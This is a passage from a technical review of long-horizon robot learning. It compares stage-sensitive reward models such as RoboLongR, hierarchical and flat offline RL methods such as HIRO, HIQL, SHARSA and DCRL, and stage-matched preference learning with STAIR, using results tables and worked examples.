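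Coverage also never falls, so a robot that put the object in the drawer, took it out again and closed the drawer would keep its credit for the second frame. The reward machine above would instead return to u₁.

### How RoboLongR learns the order

*RoboLongR* learns a progress score from demonstrations, without a reward machine. Successful demonstrations never show a robot closing the drawer before putting the object in, so Chen and colleagues create such examples by cutting a video into segments and swapping two of them, which changes "open, place, close" to "open, close, place".

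The training targets keep their original values until the first out-of-place segment and are zero from then on. If a demonstration has 90 frames and each stage takes 30, the original targets rise to 0.11 after opening, 0.44 after placing and 1 after closing. In the shuffled version, they rise to 0.11, then drop to zero for the last 60 frames. The model can't predict both sets of targets from single images, because the same image of a closing drawer has a high target in one video and zero in the other.

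The model therefore needs memory. It can directly access up to 100 frames, but an attempt can last 500 steps, so the frames showing the drawer being opened may have dropped out long before the robot closes it. To carry information from earlier frames, the model uses a recurrent state, a list of 512 numbers that it updates as the video continues.

The first of two training rounds cuts each video into equal segments. The second cuts where the model's own progress curve bends most sharply, and uses that curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the new target. Chen and colleagues also replace some segments with the same stage from another successful demonstration. These videos contain cuts but keep the stages in the correct order, so the model should be less likely to treat every cut as a mistake.

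The policy first learns by behaviour cloning and then practises with the progress score as its reward at every step. The policy may find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so the system checks whether each attempt succeeded. If three attempts in a row at the same task fail after reaching a score above 0.65, the system trains the reward model to score every frame of those attempts as zero. This correction is crude because, if the robot opened the drawer properly and then closed it empty, the reward model also learns to score the opening lower.

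### Results on 18 tasks

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on 88 simulated tasks and a public collection of robot videos, then tested it on 18 other long tasks. On each of the 18 tasks, the policy learned from 20 demonstrations and practised for 200,000 steps. They ran the training three times and tested each policy on 50 attempts.

They divided the tasks into two groups before training any policies. Nine have a strong order imposed by physics. To empty a dishwasher, for instance, the robot must open the door, pull out the rack and only then remove a plate. The other nine are mostly flexible, such as setting a table, where the items can go down in any order. Average success rates were:

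| Method | All 18 tasks | Strongly ordered | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLongR | 31.8% | 37.8% | 25.9% |
| ReWiND, progress without stages | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| Stage prediction with a monotonicity penalty | 20.1% | 20.9% | about 19% |
| Behaviour cloning only | 7.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Sparse reward | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| LIV | 2.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Before rounding, RoboLongR led ReWiND by 14.2 percentage points on the strongly ordered tasks and 4.2 on the flexible ones. When putting an item in a drawer, RoboLongR succeeded 49.3% of the time, compared with 34.0% for ReWiND. We would expect a larger lead on the strongly ordered tasks if RoboLongR's advantage came from sensitivity to order. The two groups of tasks also require different movements, but behaviour cloning did about equally well on both, so neither group was much harder to begin with.

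Removing parts of the system gives more direct evidence:

| Part removed | Success rate | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled videos | 24.3% | 7.5 |
| Correction after high-scoring failures | 28.4% | 3.4 |
| Recurrent memory | 28.9% | 2.9 |
| Stage schedule | 29.8% | 2.0 |

Without shuffling, RoboLongR was only 1.7 points ahead of ReWiND, so the shuffled videos account for most of its lead. The main comparison is somewhat unfair because ReWiND did not have the correction step, but RoboLongR was still 5.8 points ahead without that step. Removing the recurrent memory caused only a small loss, even though the method depends on history, probably because the model still had access to up to 100 frames, which may often be enough.

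### Does the model recognise the wrong order?

Chen and colleagues also tested the reward model directly on 180 new demonstrations, each paired with a copy in which they had swapped some segments. RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher average score in 90.0% of pairs, compared with 55.0% for ReWiND, which is barely better than guessing. The average gap between the two versions' scores was 0.40 for RoboLongR and 0.04 for ReWiND. Both models were good at spotting rewound videos, and their errors on ordinary demonstrations were similar.

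RoboLongR was likely to score high on this test because some of the swaps were of a type used in its training. The model might also have detected the cuts instead of the order. Cuts in correctly ordered videos lowered its average score by only 0.05, which suggests that cuts were not the main cue. However, these cuts did not exactly match those in the swapped videos.

The usual test of a progress model checks whether its scores rise through a successful video, and it would not have revealed this difference. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for such models, cautions that a high score on this kind of test doesn't prove that a model uses history effectively, because progress and elapsed time are correlated in successful attempts.

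### Trials on a real robot

Chen and colleagues compared RoboLongR with ReWiND on a real arm, with ten trials per task for each method. Both started with the same ten demonstrations of each task and had the same amount of practice. A person who didn't know which method was in use judged success from video.

| Task | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Put object in drawer and close it | 2/10 | 7/10 |
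| Fetch a tool and wipe a board | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Stack three cups and put them in a basket | 2/10 | 5/10 |
| Build an arch from three blocks | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Total | 10/40 | 23/40 |

The overall gap, 57.5% against 25.0%, is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten trials are too few to establish a difference on any single task. In separate recordings of failed attempts, RoboLongR's scores stayed clearly below those for successes on three of the tasks. On the wiping task, its score rose a little near the end of the failed attempt, as the scene came to resemble a clean board.

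### Evidence for and against stages

RoboLongR's results support training a reward to be sensitive to the order of stages, but they don't support the idea that predicting the current stage always improves a reward model. The version with stage prediction had the same network design as RoboLongR, also received corrections during practice, and was penalized in training whenever its predicted stage went backwards. It still did 2.5 points worse than ReWiND, which has no stages in its reward.

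One explanation is that this version learned only from successful demonstrations, while ReWiND also learned from artificial failures. A model trained only on stages in the right order can identify each one by its appearance alone. It may then label an empty closing drawer "stage three" and give it a high score. The monotonicity penalty could make this worse by making the model less likely to move back a stage when the robot undoes its work. Chen and colleagues did not test stage prediction together with shuffled videos, so combining them might still help.

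Correct information about the stage can make progress models much more accurate. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested five progress models with and without information about where the robot was in the task, and found that this information reduced their errors by about four fifths. Without it, one model gave nearly the same score after each of eight button presses, because the images were almost identical.

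Every policy in the RoboLongR comparison also used stages to some extent. All the methods that practised, including ReWiND and the sparse reward, used the same stage-conditioned policy and schedule, so the experiment compares rewards within a system that already uses stages.

That policy also has no memory. It receives the current images, the robot's position and a stage number that stays fixed throughout each attempt, so it can't tell a full closed drawer from an empty one, even though the reward model can. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *PACE*, using robots that follow a demonstration. In their test, a robot moved a block to a coloured area and then back to its starting place, so similar views came up at different stages. A policy with a memory of its own actions succeeded 73.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for an earlier method. In a breakdown of 30 attempts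 per method, failures caused by acting out the wrong stage fell from 14 to 1. Training the policy to attend to the right stage of the demonstration didn't help without the memory, but it may have helped alongside it, because the breakdown didn't include memory without stage training.

### When more than one order is valid

Shuffling can also penalise a robot for following an acceptable order. If a demonstration places a plate, then a fork, then a glass, swapping the last two sets the table equally well, but RoboLongR's training sets the target to zero from the start of the first swapped segment onwards. If another demonstration uses the swapped order, the model receives conflicting targets for it. RoboLongR still beat ReWiND on all nine flexible tasks, so this problem didn't outweigh its other advantages, but it may be one reason why the lead was smaller.

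A reward machine can allow several orders if the designer lists them. For three items in a fixed order, it needs four states, one for each number of items placed, from zero to three. To allow any order, it has to record which items are in place, which takes 2³ = 8 states. Ten items need 11 states in a fixed order and 1,024 in any order.

In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) generate the alternatives automatically from a description of what each action requires and achieves. They prove that the best policy under a machine that allows every valid plan is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from one plan. The larger machine accepts everything the smaller one does, so an agent can still follow the single plan.

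They tested this in a grid world based on the game Minecraft. In one task, the agent had to collect either gold, which required building an iron or a rope bridge, or a gem, which required making an axe. On one map, the agent with the permissive machine went for the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent whose machine prescribed gold and a rope bridge took 63 steps. One whose machine prescribed gold and an iron bridge still couldn't finish the task after 10 million training steps.

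On all three tasks in the study, the agent learned more slowly with the permissive machine, because it had more possibilities to explore, but it earned higher rewards in the end. Varricchione and colleagues recommend the permissive machine mainly when the quality of the final policy matters most. Because the number of valid plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, they suggest using a varied selection when the full set is too large.

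## Does a hierarchy of policies help beyond better exploration?

A reward machine depends on a person or a planner to name the events that matter, but a hierarchical agent can choose its own intermediate steps. Its high-level policy makes a few broad decisions, and its low-level policy turns each one into movements. Such agents have learned simulated tasks on which flat agents, which have a single policy, made almost no progress. A 2019 study traced most of that advantage to better exploration. Later work found that hierarchies also help agents that learn only from recordings and so do no exploring.

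### Options, managers and imagined subgoals

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) built hierarchies from options. An option is a skill with its own policy and rules for where it can start and when it stops. In the drawer task, the high-level policy might choose between "grasp the handle", "pull" and "place the object", and the chosen option would control the arm until its stopping rule applied. Designers originally wrote the options by hand. Later methods learn them alongside the high-level policy, but Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that learned options often degenerate. Either an option stops after every step or one option runs for the whole episode, and both effectively remove the hierarchy.

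In feudal learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in the early 1990s, a manager gives orders and a worker earns reward for carrying them out, whether or not the orders help with the task. HIRO, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2018, works this way. Its orders are states for the worker to reach, so one worker can learn to follow all of them.

Reinforcement learning with imagined subgoals (RIS), which had some success in the spiral maze described earlier, uses subgoals only during training. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, explain that RIS generates a state between the current one and the goal, then trains a flat policy to act towards the final goal as it would towards that nearer state.

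### One cycle of a manager and a worker

Suppose the drawer task takes 500 steps and the manager sets a new subgoal every 25 steps. The two policies then divide the work like this:

| | Manager | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | Current state | Current state and subgoal |
| Chooses | A subgoal | A movement of the arm |
| Acts | Every 25 steps, 20 times in all | Every step, 500 times in all |
| Reward | Total task reward over the 25 steps | Closeness to the subgoal after each step |

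In HIRO, the subgoal is a desired change in the state. One cycle might go as follows:

1. At step 0, the manager observes the closed drawer and asks for the gripper to move 10 cm forward, to the handle.
2. The worker moves it 1 cm. There are 9 cm left, so the worker's reward is −9 and its subgoal becomes "9 cm forward".
3. The worker continues until step 25, and its reward rises as the gripper approaches the handle.
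4. The manager receives the sum of the task rewards from those 25 steps, observes the new state and sets the next subgoal.

The worker gets feedback from its first movement, even if the robot never completes the task. But under a sparse reward, the manager receives nothing for its first 19 decisions, so the hierarchy shortens the manager's problem but doesn't indicate which subgoals are useful.

Shortening the problem still reduces the effect of discounting. At γ = 0.99 per decision, a reward 20 decisions ahead keeps 82% of its value, while a reward 500 steps ahead keeps less than 1% for a flat agent.

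An agent also travels further when it explores if each decision lasts longer. If it moves one unit left or right at random on each of 500 steps, it typically ends up about √500, or 22, units from where it started. If it keeps each random direction for 25 steps, it typically ends up about 25 × √20, or 112, units away.

### Subgoals and stages

HIRO's manager replaces its subgoal on a fixed schedule, even if the worker hasn't reached it, while a stage that a designer writes normally lasts until the robot completes it. The manager's subgoal may also be something no person would name, such as "gripper 3 cm left of the handle".

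More importantly, a designer's stages add information about the task, whereas the manager has to learn its subgoals from the same rewards and data that a flat agent would have. Some hierarchies, such as MAXQ, do require a designer to define the subgoals and subtasks (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, 2025). GORDON falls in between, because it found stages in demonstrations and trained a policy for each. The experiments below mostly concern subgoals that the agent chooses, so they test whether splitting up decisions helps, not whether a designer's advice does.

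### The 2019 study of where the benefit comes from

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) was the first careful test of modern hierarchical methods. Jong, Hester and Stone had studied options in simpler grid worlds in 2008 and also identified exploration as a key benefit.

The 2019 study used a simulated four-legged robot in four tasks. The robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target, or push the block through a maze. HIRO and other hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while flat agents made negligible progress in 10 million steps.

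Nachum and colleagues separated four possible reasons for the difference:

| Claimed benefit | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training over longer periods | Reward spreads back through 20 decisions instead of 500 | Helps, but only because it uses multi-step rewards |
| Training on more meaningful actions | The value of "go north" is easier to learn than that of a joint movement | Negligible effect |
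| Exploring over longer periods | The robot keeps going in one direction for a while | Helps, even without a hierarchy |
| Exploring with more meaningful actions | The robot tries random places instead of random joint movements | Helps, even without a hierarchy |

A flat agent can also train its critic with multi-step rewards. This method adds up the actual rewards from several steps, then uses the critic's estimate for the rewards that follow.

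The first experiment by Nachum and colleagues separately varied how often the manager set subgoals and the length of the periods it learned from. HIRO usually used 10 steps for both. Any learning period longer than one step was enough, and longer periods brought no consistent gain. Longer intervals between subgoals tended to help on three of the four tasks. But even a manager that set a new subgoal at every step often made some progress, so the length of the interval could not explain the whole advantage over flat agents.

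They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, drawing 30% of its training data from HIRO's attempts and 70% from its own. With three-step rewards, the shadow agent roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the corridor. This is evidence against the hierarchy making learning easier, since in that case the shadow agent should have struggled even with good data. A flat agent that used three-step rewards without HIRO's data failed, so those rewards alone were not enough.

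The shadow agent depended on a hierarchical agent to explore for it, so the last experiment removed the hierarchy altogether. Nachum and colleagues designed two simpler ways to explore:

- *Explore & Exploit* trains one flat agent to earn the task reward and another to reach random places. It switches between them at random every few steps, choosing the task agent 80% of the time.
- *Switching Ensemble* trains five flat agents to earn the task reward and picks one at random every few steps.

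Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse at pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse at moving the obstacle. Both methods generally worked better when an agent kept control for several steps.

These results are good evidence that the robot didn't need a manager to choose its subgoals. They don't show that subgoals are useless, since Explore & Exploit also trains an agent to reach places, and the researchers chose floor positions as the goals, which suit these tasks well. Using separate networks for the policies still helped, since HIRO and both alternatives performed worse when a single network had to represent them all.

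Nachum and colleagues limited their conclusion to the designs and tasks they tested. All their hierarchies used fixed intervals, and they didn't test whether a worker trained on one task would help with another.

### Learning from recordings

A hierarchy can help a great deal even in offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings and can't explore. On a maze task with a four-legged robot, Zhou and Kao report a 16% success rate for a flat policy and 90% for hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL). HIQL learns a critic for reaching goals and then uses it to train a manager and a worker. Multi-step rewards don't explain the difference either, because the critic learns from one step at a time.

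Part of the explanation is the discounting problem described earlier, which subgoals reduce. Suppose a good action brings the robot one step closer to its goal and a bad one takes it one step further away. At γ = 0.99, the difference in value between them is

- 0.99⁴⁹⁹ − 0.99⁵⁰¹ ≈ 0.0001 for a goal 500 steps away
- 0.99²⁴ − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.016 for a subgoal 25 steps away.

An error of 0.001 in the critic's estimates could easily reverse the first comparison but not the second.

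To test whether this was the whole explanation, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy and had the critic judge its actions by how well they led to a nearby subgoal. It succeeded 55% of the time, well above 16% but far below 90%. They attribute the rest of the gap to the training examples. A recording rarely shows the best action for a distant goal, but the robot's action is often a good way to reach the place where it was 25 steps later. HIQL trains its worker on actions paired with those later places.

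Park and colleagues distinguish two horizons. The value horizon is the number of estimates a reward must pass through to reach the start of the task. The policy horizon is the distance to the goal the policy must aim for. Multi-step rewards shorten the value horizon, and subgoals shorten the policy horizon.

They tested each change on recordings with a billion steps. Subgoals were 25 steps ahead in the button puzzles and 50 in the other tasks. Behaviour cloning uses no critic, so it has only a policy horizon. SHARSA, their own method, shortens both horizons. Its manager proposes 32 subgoals that resemble states in the recordings, a critic picks the best, and a worker copies recorded actions to reach it. Success rates were:

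| Method | Move eight cubes | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle | Humanoid in giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, flat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning, with subgoals | 27% | 5% | 4% | 19% |
| Flat, one-step rewards | 0% | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| Flat, multi-step rewards | 0% | 71% | 36% | 82% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% | 48% |

The maze figures come from an earlier point in training than the others, after one million updates instead of about five million.

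The first two rows are the clearest evidence that a hierarchy helps beyond exploration. Both methods copy the same recordings and neither has a critic, so the gain on the cubes can't come from exploration or more accurate value estimates. The extra network might have helped, but a flat agent with a critic did not solve the cube task even with networks up to 35 times larger.

The 27% average covers five target arrangements with very different results. Behaviour cloning with subgoals succeeded 84% of the time on one arrangement, 29% and 18% on two others, and almost never on the remaining two.

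In the maze, shortening the value horizon was enough without a hierarchy. The flat agent with multi-step rewards beat SHARSA by 34 points. A hierarchy that is necessary on one long task can therefore hurt performance on another.

### Flat policies trained with subgoals

If subgoals help mainly during training, the agent may not need a manager afterwards. Zhou and Kao built a method called SAW on this idea:

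1. Train a critic to estimate how close each state is to each goal.
2. Train a worker to reach states that came shortly afterwards in the recordings.
3. Train a flat policy to choose, for a distant goal, the action that the worker would choose for one of those nearby states. States that the critic rates as closer to the goal get more weight.

SAW takes its subgoals from states the robot reached, whereas RIS generates them. The flat policy also learns directly from the critic, and after training it needs only the current state and the final goal.

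The SAW experiments used OGBench, a standard collection of simulated tasks with recorded data. OGBench's original recordings are far smaller than the billion-step ones above. The flat policy in the table learned from the same kind of critic as SAW.

| Task | Flat | HIQL, with subgoals | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2% | 49% | 46% |
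| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Arm, two cubes | 36% | 6% | 40% |
| Arm, drawer, window and buttons | 42% | 38% | 63% |

The giant humanoid maze can take up to 3,000 steps, so a flat policy can work over a very long horizon if training breaks up the problem. SAW's advantage mostly disappeared with camera images instead of exact positions. In the giant maze with the four-legged robot, SAW scored 10%, while a contrastive agent scored 47%. Zhou and Kao found that the critics of both SAW and HIQL became unstable on that task.

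On the two-cube task, the hierarchy did much worse than a flat policy. This seems to conflict with the eight-cube result, but the two experiments also used different learning methods and amounts of data.

### Where hierarchy still leads in 2026

In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) put the division into the critic and kept the policy flat. Their method, DCRL, splits a recording in half, then splits each half again, down to single steps. It trains the critic on the shortest pieces first and combines them by multiplication:

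value from start to goal = value from start to midpoint × value from midpoint to goal

At γ = 0.99, one step has a value of 0.99, two steps have 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and four have 0.9801 × 0.9801, or about 0.961. Each round of combining doubles the number of steps covered, so a 512-step recording needs only nine rounds, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. A second training objective joins parts of different recordings to find shorter routes.

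The order of training matters a lot. When Jeon and Lee trained the critic on long pieces before short ones, success in the giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. Splitting pieces at a random point instead of the midpoint made almost no difference.

They compared DCRL with earlier methods on five of the hardest OGBench tasks, using 100 million recorded steps for the four cubes and a billion for the rest:

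| Task | Flat, multi-step rewards | HIQL | SHARSA | DCRL (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 78% | 25% | 42% | 93% |
| 20-button puzzle | 92% | 12% | 90% | 100% |
| 24-button puzzle | 53% | 4% | 55% | 87% |
| Four cubes | 21% | 62% | 74% | 37% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Average | 49% | 21% | 55% | 64% |

DCRL had the best average, but SHARSA did twice as well as DCRL with four cubes and three times as well with eight. The cube tasks have shorter horizons than the humanoid maze, so horizon length alone can't explain why SHARSA, the hierarchical method, does better on them. Jeon and Lee leave the reason open.

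The behaviour cloning results suggest that the policy is part of the problem. With eight cubes in the wrong places, a flat policy must determine from the final arrangement both which cube to move now and how to move the arm. A manager can choose the next change to the arrangement and leave the movement to the worker. The recordings may also suit this division, because a program made them by moving random cubes one at a time to random places.

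Another test required a simulated arm to complete four different tasks in a row. DCRL, the best flat method, did slightly better than the best hierarchical method, finishing all four tasks in 8% of attempts compared with 3%. The other flat methods finished all four in 0% of attempts. Sequences of distinct tasks remain very hard for all of these methods.

### What hierarchy costs

A manager may set an impossible subgoal, such as an object halfway through the front of the drawer, and the worker then tries for 25 steps to reach it. SHARSA reduces this risk by proposing subgoals like those in its recordings, and other systems check each proposal before using it. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refines subgoals in stages and selects them partly by whether the agent can reach them.

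Less detailed subgoals are easier to predict but can leave out information the worker needs. In the giant mazes, Zhou and Kao found that HIQL failed when its manager had to predict every detail of the robot's state. But SAW did worse when its worker received HIQL's compressed subgoals instead of full states.

Training the manager and worker together can also be unstable, because the effect of an order changes as the worker learns. Suppose the manager ordered a movement of 10 cm and the untrained worker moved only 3 cm. Once the worker has improved, the same order produces 10 cm, so training on the old record would teach the manager the wrong effect. HIRO replaces the order in the record with one that would probably make the current worker repeat the recorded actions. It chooses from ten candidates, including the original order and the change that actually occurred, and in this case would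 probably choose something close to 3 cm.

This correction is only approximate. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that the current worker still wouldn't repeat the old actions exactly, so it would reach different states, and the differences would add up over the interval.

Finally, bad subgoals can make the route longer even if the worker follows them perfectly. Suppose the goal is 40 steps away, but the manager picks a subgoal 25 steps away that is still 30 steps from the goal. The worker takes the shortest path on both parts and needs 55 steps, 15 more than necessary. A flat policy doesn't have to pass through the subgoal. When the agent can observe everything relevant, some flat policy is at least as good as the best hierarchical one.

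The worker can also lose efficiency. SHARSA's worker copies recorded actions, so it works best when the recordings are close to optimal over short distances. When Park and colleagues gave the worker its own critic to choose between actions, success in the giant humanoid maze rose from 48% to 59%. The flat agent with multi-step rewards reached 82%.

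## Should people compare behaviour only within the same stage?

Training a reward model on people's choices between short clips requires deciding which clips to pair. If clips from a long task are paired at random, the two will often come from different stages, such as reaching for a drawer handle and gripping it.

### How choices become a reward

Most of these systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as partly random. The reward model gives every step of a clip a reward. If the rewards in clips A and B add up to R_A and R_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

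P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

Suppose clips A and B each have three steps. The rewards in A are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 2, and those in B are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1. The predicted probability that the person chooses A is e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The training loss is minus the log of the probability of the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce this loss, and the agent then learns from them as it would from any other reward.

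Adding 10 to both sums would leave the probability at 0.73. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain only the relative order of clips, so many different step-by-step rewards can fit the same labels.

### Reaching compared with grasping

Suppose a person's judgements follow these values:

| Clip | Value |
|---|---|
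| Reaches smoothly | 3 |
| Reaches clumsily | 1 |
| Grasps firmly | 8 |
| Grasps clumsily | 6 |

Four of the six possible pairs mix the two stages, and the grasping clip is better in all four. Those labels teach the reward model that grasping is worth more than reaching. Only the other two pairs, which each compare clips from the same stage, teach it to tell good technique from bad.

Luan and colleagues call this problem stage misalignment. To check whether people favour later stages, they compared pairs of one-second clips from expert attempts at simulated tasks, and tended to rate the clip from later in the attempt as better. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the researchers judged the clips themselves and made only 20 judgements per task. Their instructions also described the finished state, such as a window that is clearly open, which may have biased them towards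 later clips.

### How STAIR chooses clips

STAIR, which Luan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, tries to pair clips from the same stage without any stage labels. It uses temporal distance, a measure of how hard it is for the current policy to get from one state to another:

d(x, y) = ln [ p(y from y) / p(y from x) ]

Here p is the discounted probability of being in state y, starting from either y or x. If the robot always takes k steps to get from x to y, the distance is k × ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.99, that is about 0.1 for 10 steps and 1 for 100 steps. STAIR learns the distance with the InfoNCE loss, which is also used to train the single-goal agent's critic.

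The stage difference between two clips is the average of four temporal distances: start to start, end to end, and each clip's start to the other's end. For simplicity, suppose the temporal distance between two points is the number of steps between them on a single route, in either direction.

| First clip | Second clip | Four distances | Stage difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 50 | Steps 10 to 60 | 10, 10, 60, 40 | 30 |
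| Steps 0 to 50 | Steps 200 to 250 | 200, 200, 250, 150 | 200 |

STAIR also trains three copies of the reward model and measures how much they disagree about each pair, because a label is more informative when the answer is uncertain. It rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1, then selects the pairs with the highest values of

(2 − stage difference) × (0.1 + disagreement)

STAIR favours pairs from the same stage but doesn't exclude others. At a disagreement of 0.5, a pair with no stage difference scores 1.2, while a pair with the largest stage difference scores 0.6. The second pair's score rises to 1.1 if its disagreement is at the maximum.

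The system keeps relearning the distance as the policy improves, and success fell when Luan and colleagues updated the distance less often. Using the time each clip was recorded also worked less well, perhaps because slow and fast attempts reach the same stage at different times.

Temporal distance only approximates a difference in stage. A gripper 1 cm from the handle and a gripper closed around it are a few steps apart but in different stages, while the two ends of a slow reach are many steps apart but in the same stage. In a blind test of 50 pairs per task, the researchers judged that more pairs came from the same stage with STAIR than with PEBBLE, an earlier preference method.

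### How many comparisons does matching save?

Suppose a task has three stages with four possible actions in each, making 12 stage-action pairs. Sorting n items takes roughly n × log₂ n comparisons, so sorting all 12 pairs together takes about 12 × 3.58 = 43. Sorting only the actions within each stage takes about 3 × (4 × 2) = 24.

Luan and colleagues generalise this in two propositions about the worst case, with S stages and A actions in each. In the first, comparing across stages takes on the order of S·A·log(S·A) extra labels. The second assumes that the stage alone decides every comparison between stages. Only pairs from the same stage then help to rank its actions, and because only about one random pair in S is of this kind, the number of extra labels rises to the order of S²·A·log A.

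These bounds overstate how many comparisons the agent needs. To act well, it needs to know only the best action in each stage. Finding the best of four actions takes three comparisons, so all three stages take nine. Luan and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming a worst case in which the agent needs the full ranking.

The proof of the first bound also counts too few orderings as correct. Twelve actions in three stages of four can be ordered in about 479 million ways, and the proof would count only 3! = 6 of them as correct. But any ordering that ranks the four actions within each stage correctly gives the right policy, even if the stages are interleaved, and there are 34,650 of these. When all of them are counted, both approaches need the same amount of information, about 14 yes-or-no answers. Same-stage comparisons still have an advantage over random ones because they don't use labels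 on pairs that can't help, which is the basis of the second bound.

Luan and colleagues tested this advantage in a simulated chain of 100 stages with five actions each. Each action had a random value from 0 to 10, and each stage added a random bonus. If pairs of actions were drawn at random, only about one in 125 would come from the same stage. Same-stage comparisons led to faster learning, as the theory predicts. But every action moves the agent on to the next stage, so the agent never has to learn how to finish a stage.

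The third proposition is about whether real tasks have stages. Luan and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the timestep of a single state taken from an expert's attempt to open a door, drawer or window. It was right 81% of the time. They define a measure, from 0 to 1, of how clearly an attempt divides into an ordered chain of stages. If the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, this measure is at least the square of the classifier's accuracy, or about 0.66.

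That result shows that states change predictably over time, which is a weaker property than having distinct stages. In the proof, the stages are equal blocks of time, and the bound holds for any number of them. A gripper moving in a straight line at a steady speed would get a perfect score, though few people would divide its movement into stages.

### Results on simulated robots

STAIR did better than five other preference methods on seven multi-stage tasks, with success rates close to 100% on most of them. The comparison with PEBBLE is the most informative because the two methods share most of their settings and the same measure of disagreement. They differ mainly in whether the choice of clips takes stages into account. On the door-opening task, with five training runs per method, the average success rates were:

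| Labels | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| 2,000 | 77.8% | 28.8% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 85.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.5% |

Choosing clips by temporal distance therefore saves many labels on this task. It is less certain that matching stages is the reason, because STAIR also beat PEBBLE, and roughly matched the other methods, on three walking and running tasks with no obvious stages. Luan and colleagues suggest that choosing clips this way creates a curriculum on those tasks. For a four-legged robot, the first comparisons might be between moments just before and after a fall, and later ones between different gaits once the robot rarely falls. Such a curriculum might also explain some of the gain on multi-stage tasks.

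In these training runs, a script rather than a person labelled the clips, choosing the one with the higher total task reward. Because the script only compared totals, the experiments don't test whether matching makes the choice easier for people. When 10% of the script's answers were wrong, STAIR's success rate at sweeping a block into a hole fell from about 91% to 49%. PEBBLE's was 30% under the same conditions.

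### What same-stage comparisons leave out

If people compared clips only within the same stage, we could not learn from their labels how much one stage is worth relative to another. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step of a stage raises both clips' total rewards equally, so the Bradley–Terry probability doesn't change.

Comparisons within a stage can't determine which stage should earn more reward. Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 per step for gripping a drawer handle and 0.1 per step for pulling the drawer open. It could still rank every pair of grips and every pair of pulls correctly, and a model with the two amounts swapped would fit the labels equally well. But over 100 steps, a robot would earn 30 for holding the handle and only 10 for pulling, so it would learn to keep holding. Training needs something else to make finishing the stage worthwhile, such as a success bonus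 or comparisons between stages.

Two clips can be worth comparing even if they end in different stages. For example, both might start with the gripper on the handle, but one robot keeps holding while the other begins to pull. The label then directly shows which choice is better. STAIR can select such a pair. If one clip stays at step 0 and the other goes from 0 to 50, the four distances are 0, 50, 50 and 0, which average 25, the same as for two clips that both go from 0 to 50. Selecting such pairs may be one reason STAIR's robots finish their tasks.

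### Matching the starting point

Matching the starting point also avoids a dispute about how people judge clips. The Bradley–Terry model above assumes that people add up rewards. They may instead judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from that point. People could then prefer a smooth reach to a clumsy grasp, even if grasping has the higher reward. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), research from 2022 found that regret predicted human labels better than summed rewards did. The two accounts predict the same preferences when both attempts start and end in the same states and actions have predictable effects. But regret alone doesn't explain the preference for later clips in the STAIR test, because expert clips should all have little regret.

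Human corrections automatically produce pairs of behaviours with the same starting point. When a person takes over from a robot, the system can compare what the person did with what the robot had planned to do from that point. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) compares the two at matching points of progress as well as overall, because a single overall label may not show where they differ.

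Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, compare attempts stage by stage, but only if the robot has completed the previous stage. Hand-written rules mark the boundaries, such as the moment the gripper touches the object. The method trains the policy directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. In effect, it replaces the summed rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the average change in the log-probability of each clip's actions. Average success rates for two pretrained robot policies on two sets of simulated tasks were:

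| Training | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | π0.5, SimplerEnv | π0.5, ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 41.7% | 15.0% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
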